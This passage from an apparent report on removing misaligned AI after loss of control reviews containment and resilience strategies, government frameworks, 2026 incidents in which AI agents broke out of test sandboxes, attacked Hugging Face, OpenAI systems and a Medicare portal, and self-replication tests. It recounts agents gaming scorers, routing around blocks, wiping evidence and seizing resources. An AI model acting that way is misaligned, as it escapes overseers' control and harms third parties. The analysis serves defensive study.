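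Gruetzemacher calls the first step "containment", by which he means a temporary emergency measure. The AI may survive it in a restricted form. If defenders lift the restrictions while copies remain, they could end up almost where they started, and the AI might stay quiet to encourage them to do so. They could prevent this by leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, but he doubts that societies would accept that unless the incident had come close to an existential catastrophe.

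The right response also depends on whether the AI is resisting. If several systems are merely interacting too fast for people to supervise, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse might be enough. Against an AI that resists, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate, increasingly severe steps that stay in force until defenders verify that the threat is gone. He classifies resisting AIs by their capability and by how widely or deeply they have established themselves.

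| | Not yet established | Widely or deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to stop | A swarm of self-copying agents, each unsophisticated but hard to remove together |
| Highly capable | A recent escapee that still depends on computers defenders can identify | A power-seeking system that has prepared for attempts to stop it |

Defenders couldn't tell from a count of forty copies whether they faced simple agents or a highly capable AI that had just escaped. Forty copies of such an AI could call for a much faster response than thousands of simple agents.

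If loss of control cannot be reversed, no response plan will help. The only protection is preparing the world in advance so that the same AI could not escape human control, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a hardware-enforced permission, and power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

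Such defences wouldn't require people to outthink the AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. It could still try to persuade the person in charge of the controls, but the attempt might fail or be discovered. A forum reply to their work, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, adds that safeguards able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against people who used an obedient one to seize power.

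A second kind of resilience limits the harm that shutdowns do. Gruetzemacher suggests more secure food and medicine supplies and backup power. If such preparations cut the cost of the shutdown described earlier from $10 billion to $2 billion, it would equal the expected cost of a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, which could also discourage an AI that weighs its chances before making a bid for power.

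Gruetzemacher considers resilience more politically achievable than slowing AI development. He admits that identifying all the necessary safeguards would take significant resources, and that it is unclear which organisation could do it. He says no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

A society could still run its own power stations, courts and armed forces even if it never found the last forty copies of a misaligned AI, so evidence that elimination is difficult is weak evidence that regaining control would be impossible.

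Agreement between these works isn't fully independent evidence. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on his work.

### What governments have in place

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for dealing with loss of control and a clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Early warning depended mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with limited independent checking. The paper recommended a shared definition, tracking of computing resources, protection for whistleblowers and regular drills by developers. It also asked governments to consider making companies report incidents.

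Definitions of loss of control still differ. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described it as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Gruetzemacher's definition covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same forty copies were an emergency.

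Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning scale from 0 to 5 in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The scale uses seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 1, these signs appear only in research. At Level 3, there are repeated incidents in real use, and at Level 5, controls have failed and the AI is causing large-scale harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level, and warn that dangerous systems may already be in widespread use by Level 4.

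The scale could help governments decide when to prepare, but it would be less useful once copies had escaped, because it doesn't track how many there are or whether defenders are removing them faster than they multiply. Several of the signs also involve concealment, so fewer sightings wouldn't necessarily mean better behaviour. IST also ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident, which revealed a gap in understanding of its possible consequences.

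Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning is mainly aimed at educating members of Congress, so it may do more to shape later laws than to remove copies of a misaligned AI.

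A proposal with bipartisan support in the United States would require a kill switch on advanced AI. Experts have questioned whether turning off every AI system is viable. The switch could help a company stop an AI in its own data centre, but not a copy that has escaped.

Official concern has grown since the incidents of summer 2026. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wants more action against unauthorised activity by AI agents. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that companies had moved quickly to tighten restrictions, but that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI capabilities. Better detection would especially help with elimination, because the power to shut down any computer is of limited use to a government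 that doesn't know which computers hold copies of the AI. Some governments may have better plans than they have published, and they would have good reason to keep them secret, since a misaligned AI could read published plans.

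## Tests and incidents involving AI systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 several companies had to respond to AI agents that had broken into other people's computers. How much these incidents show about removing misaligned AI depends largely on where the agents were running. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of rogue behaviour. Breaking in means getting into a computer without permission. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment where an AI is meant to work. In a full escape, the AI would run on hardware that its developer doesn't control. In insider infiltration, it would misuse a trusted position within an organisation. In October, Sourbut counted only the first two as having happened and called the others "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

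By late November, nobody had publicly reported a full escape, but this is only mildly reassuring because some companies took months to discover break-ins by their agents. Infiltration is harder to rule out. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI suspects it wrote them as an accidental effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions. Writing the scripts falls well short of infiltration, but an infiltrator might prepare in much the same way.

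### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face started with an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran its agents with some safeguards switched off, inside isolated environments (sandboxes) meant to keep them off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that its models have never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

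OpenAI had several warnings. Since May, agents that were meant to work separately had been leaving messages for one another on an internal service for downloading software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the service and crashed it. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control, so it rebuilt the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the flaws it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

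This first clean-up removed the access the agents had gained, but the same models went back to the same unsolvable tasks, with as much reason as before to look for a way out. Defenders who delete copies of a misaligned AI without dealing with whatever produces them could get the same result.

The agents first got into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. Within 13 hours of running their first command there, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, the last of them on the afternoon of 13 July, according to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

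Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, though it isn't clear exactly when. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the last recorded action was on Monday, that would put detection on Saturday, the day the intrusion began. On either account, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

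The Record reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about other activity, which turned out to be agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

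On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. They took a week from the end of the attack to make the connection, even though both were investigating and neither had any reason to protect the attacker. The officials in RAND's exercise, who couldn't settle on a response until they knew whom to blame, might have had to wait at least as long.

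### What the clean-up missed

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found another version of the model still in use, with little traffic, and shut it down.

OpenAI missed a running version of its own model during a company-wide search, even though OpenAI controlled every computer involved and nothing suggests that the model was hiding. Finding the last copies of a misaligned AI on strangers' computers would be harder, because the searchers would not control the machines and the AI would be hiding.

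On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting every copy of the earlier agents' model wouldn't have prevented this. Population models that count only running copies leave out stolen passwords, tools and messages, which could help a new lineage start from where an old one stopped.

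Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, they found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and estimated that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for the earlier warnings and the later clean-up.

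### Incidents discovered months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), the agent read files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal government server. Australia began a forensic investigation. The month between discovery and notification was a harmful delay because the people best placed to inspect the server didn't know they needed to.

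On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by models it had mistakenly connected to the internet during security tests. Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems before its removal, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

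Anthropic found these cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of past tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic missed the fourth incident at first even though, unlike defenders looking for an AI at large, it had a written record of what its agents had done.

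| Incident | Time to detection | Time to stop after detection | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, as handled by Hugging Face | At most about two days | At most about two days | Stolen data and credentials; no known tampering with public models |
| The same agents, as handled by OpenAI | 11 days after they regained internet access | Hours to begin stopping the tests; ten days to find the last known version of the main model | Keys and code that another model had already reused |
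| Medicare portal | About two months | Apparently over by then | Files on a government server, under investigation |
| Anthropic's first three disclosures | Found only by later review | Apparently over by then | Deleted records; a malicious package that had run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic's fourth disclosure | About seven months | Apparently over by then | An outsider's personal data had been exposed |

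In most of these cases, the developer didn't notice what its own agents were doing. Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* reports that Meta learned of a similar incident from a testing partner. Hugging Face did much better at noticing, perhaps because the agents broke into its own servers and took thousands of actions there. A single agent reading a few files is much harder to notice.

The public cases may not be typical. Coleman (2026) reports in a personal newsletter, *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and disclosed 27 of those cases. No court has tested the claim. If the claim is accurate, the public cases could make detection look slower or faster than it usually is, since the undisclosed cases might have been minor ones that staff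 stopped quickly or embarrassing ones that they found late.

Counts of incidents have a similar weakness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 reports a day of lost control in the month to 7 August 2026, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. But people were also paying much more attention by August. In November some Americans suspected AI of causing outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the aviation authority. As IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* explains, investigators traced them to ordinary technical faults.

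### Stopping an AI on its developer's own computers

None of the agents in these incidents was running where its operators couldn't stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left small control programs on its servers, but the models that decided what to do next were running at OpenAI. Once OpenAI stopped the models, they couldn't send any more instructions. The time it took to stop them therefore depended mostly on how long people took to notice the attack and decide to act.

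Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he describes how an AI might arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, with the company either paid or unaware. If even one copy of the model had done this in July, OpenAI could have stopped its tests, locked up the weights and rebuilt its systems without affecting that copy.

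Hugging Face's response is more relevant because the company had no power over the computers where the agents were running. It still ended the intrusion within days by clearing its own machines and cancelling stolen credentials. In disease-control terms, this was elimination in one area while the source remained active elsewhere. The agents could have moved on to a less careful target, and some of them went on to attack OpenAI. A campaign against misaligned AI at large would need thousands of organisations to do what Hugging Face did, including many without a capable security team.

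There is slightly better evidence of how agents behave when somebody is trying to keep them out. In October the company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain answers to maths problems that didn't exist and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article based on a BleepingComputer report, describes how about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes a maths test, on 20 October. Epoch noticed and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours Epoch received 487 messages from them and 36,411 requests to a page it had set up to test them.

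When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one. After the researchers blocked that route, the agents tried others. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. Here too, the agents' operator could switch them off, but the agents adapted to each block within a single experiment. A removal rate measured before they adapted would therefore have been too optimistic.

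### Failures of security or signs of misalignment

Many security specialists blame the people who ran the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and called the sandboxes' security extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also advises OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. A specialist quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* accepted that the models had shown serious capability but argued that poor containment isn't evidence that an AI chose to escape. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attackers' speed and autonomy were new but their methods were familiar.

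Much of the evidence supports this reading. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives ordinary users, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The outside investigators also found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Some agents persuaded others to end their own runs to gather information for the group, and an AI that valued its own survival would probably not have agreed.

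Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have stopped them if it had known. That makes them misaligned by the definition used here, even if their aims were short-lived. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had become more common during training because both sometimes earned a reward. Better sandboxes would contain that tendency but wouldn't remove it. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

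The July clean-up was probably easier because the agents were only trying to pass a test, so it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to remove an AI that is trying to survive. But an AI could also persist without trying to survive, because its task never ends. The Trajectory Labs agents, for example, kept returning because someone had told them never to stop.

Some agents have also sought resources that a self-sustaining AI would need. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed its own tests and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune reported that agents running on a Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. These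 are among the Institute's most worrying security findings, because a later investigator might have found no trace of these actions.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested in controlled settings whether an AI that broke out could go on to escape fully. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, getting money or computing power, and keeping the copy running despite attempts to regain control. It tests these with 20 types of task. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 types, and on the hardest versions of nine.

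Those chances are for at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time. Outside a test, a failed attempt might alert someone, so an AI wouldn't always get ten. The models also failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use, and had trouble setting up copies that lasted. The Institute tested each part of the process separately, often with simulated companies. It treats failure on these tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

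In 2026, Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, tested a longer part of the process by telling models to break into another computer and set up a working copy there. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (Basckeira, 2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a much smaller Qwen model each reached 33%. The Qwen result may matter more for removing misaligned AI, because that model ran on a single high-end chip.

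The researchers had planted the security flaws for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He also thought a large model would be easy to detect because it would have to send 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each copy. That seems right for a well-monitored company, but less so for a neglected server or a home connection that streams video all day.

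Palisade's success rates aren't enough to use in the earlier population model, because nobody has measured how many real computers are as weak as those in the test, or how many an AI could try before someone noticed. Suppose one computer in a thousand is that weak, and a copy succeeds on 81% of them. A copy that tries ten computers a day produces about 0.008 new copies daily, and defenders who remove 1% of copies a day can keep R below 1. A copy that tries a thousand a day produces about 0.8, and defenders have to find the average copy within about 30 hours to keep R below 1.

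Anthropic published tests on cheaper hardware on 12 October. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could complete many of the steps for spreading between household devices, but struggled to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model from China, completed the whole process in a simplified test with some security removed. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

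The company's researchers also got 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a 2025 botnet that included more than 1.8 million Android devices. At 15 devices per copy, that is enough for about 120,000 copies, so a lack of expensive chips may limit misaligned AI less than expected. These copies would run slowly, lose devices whenever someone unplugged one, and probably do less harm than a few copies in a data centre, but they could be well suited to keeping the AI available to spread again after it was removed elsewhere.

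Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect and also preparing for replicating AI that is "here to stay". They therefore expect containment, at least for weak systems. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones. Its projection also extends a trend in simplified tests to a task that no model has completed in real conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet in 6 to 12 months, which none of these tests comes close to demonstrating.

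### AI systems that find and repair flaws

Defenders also used AI in July. Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own", and Simonnet reports that an AI model helped it reconstruct the sequence of events within hours. The closed models it tried had refused to help, presumably because analysing an attack looks much like planning one, so the company used a freely available Chinese model. Safeguards against misuse had therefore slowed Hugging Face down, and OpenAI had switched off some of the same safeguards for the attackers.

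The attack also led to repairs. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software service its agents had taken over, about the flaws they had used. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's next release listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. In November, AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. American agencies told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect their systems. Anthropic has worked with an American national laboratory on using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do.

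Anthropic observes that much of the real-world harm in computer security comes from publicly known flaws that have been patched on only some devices. AI can make this worse, because attackers can use it to turn a published fix into a working attack before slower organisations install the fix. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals were already using an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins.

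Finding flaws faster helps defenders most where updates are automatic. A large cloud company can repair its servers within hours, while an off-brand TV box may never receive an update. AI-aided defence could clear misaligned AI from the best-maintained computers but leave it on neglected ones, as happened with the Conficker worm.

### The supply of new systems

A misaligned AI doesn't have to escape if anyone can download its weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, people outside the leading companies can run a model comparable to each new closed one within months, on hardware the closed model's developer has never controlled.

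Most open models aren't dangerously misaligned, and most people who run them have ordinary purposes. But some of these models may cheat and probe as OpenAI's agents did, and their operators may not monitor them at all. If the four-month gap applied to the abilities that agents used against Hugging Face in July, open models would have reached that level in about November. But the gap is an average across many tasks, so open models could be further behind in hacking or in working for days without help. In Anthropic's replication tests, GLM-5.2 was the only open model that finished.

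This makes reintroduction much harder to stop. If defenders remove every running copy of a misaligned open model, thousands of people may still have the file, and one of them could restart it out of curiosity, for profit or without knowing it was misaligned. Even if everyone deleted the file, a similar model would probably appear within months. Each release could add to the steady arrivals that kept the modelled population above zero, however quickly defenders removed copies.

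The four-month gap also gives defenders some time. A company with the best closed model could use it to find flaws that open models will be able to exploit four months later, and software makers could fix them before then. Four months is long enough for a cloud company to install the fixes, but not for everyone, as the slow uptake of the Conficker patch showed. Defenders also need permission to use the best models for this work, and Hugging Face didn't have that permission when it needed it.

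Companies' lead over open models may be longer than the gap between released models, because companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased. Defenders could also have more copies of AI working for them, as Karnofsky expects, since large companies can run far more copies than people with a few chips can. That advantage could last even if open models caught up completely, as long as people trying to stop misaligned AI kept most of the world's computing power.
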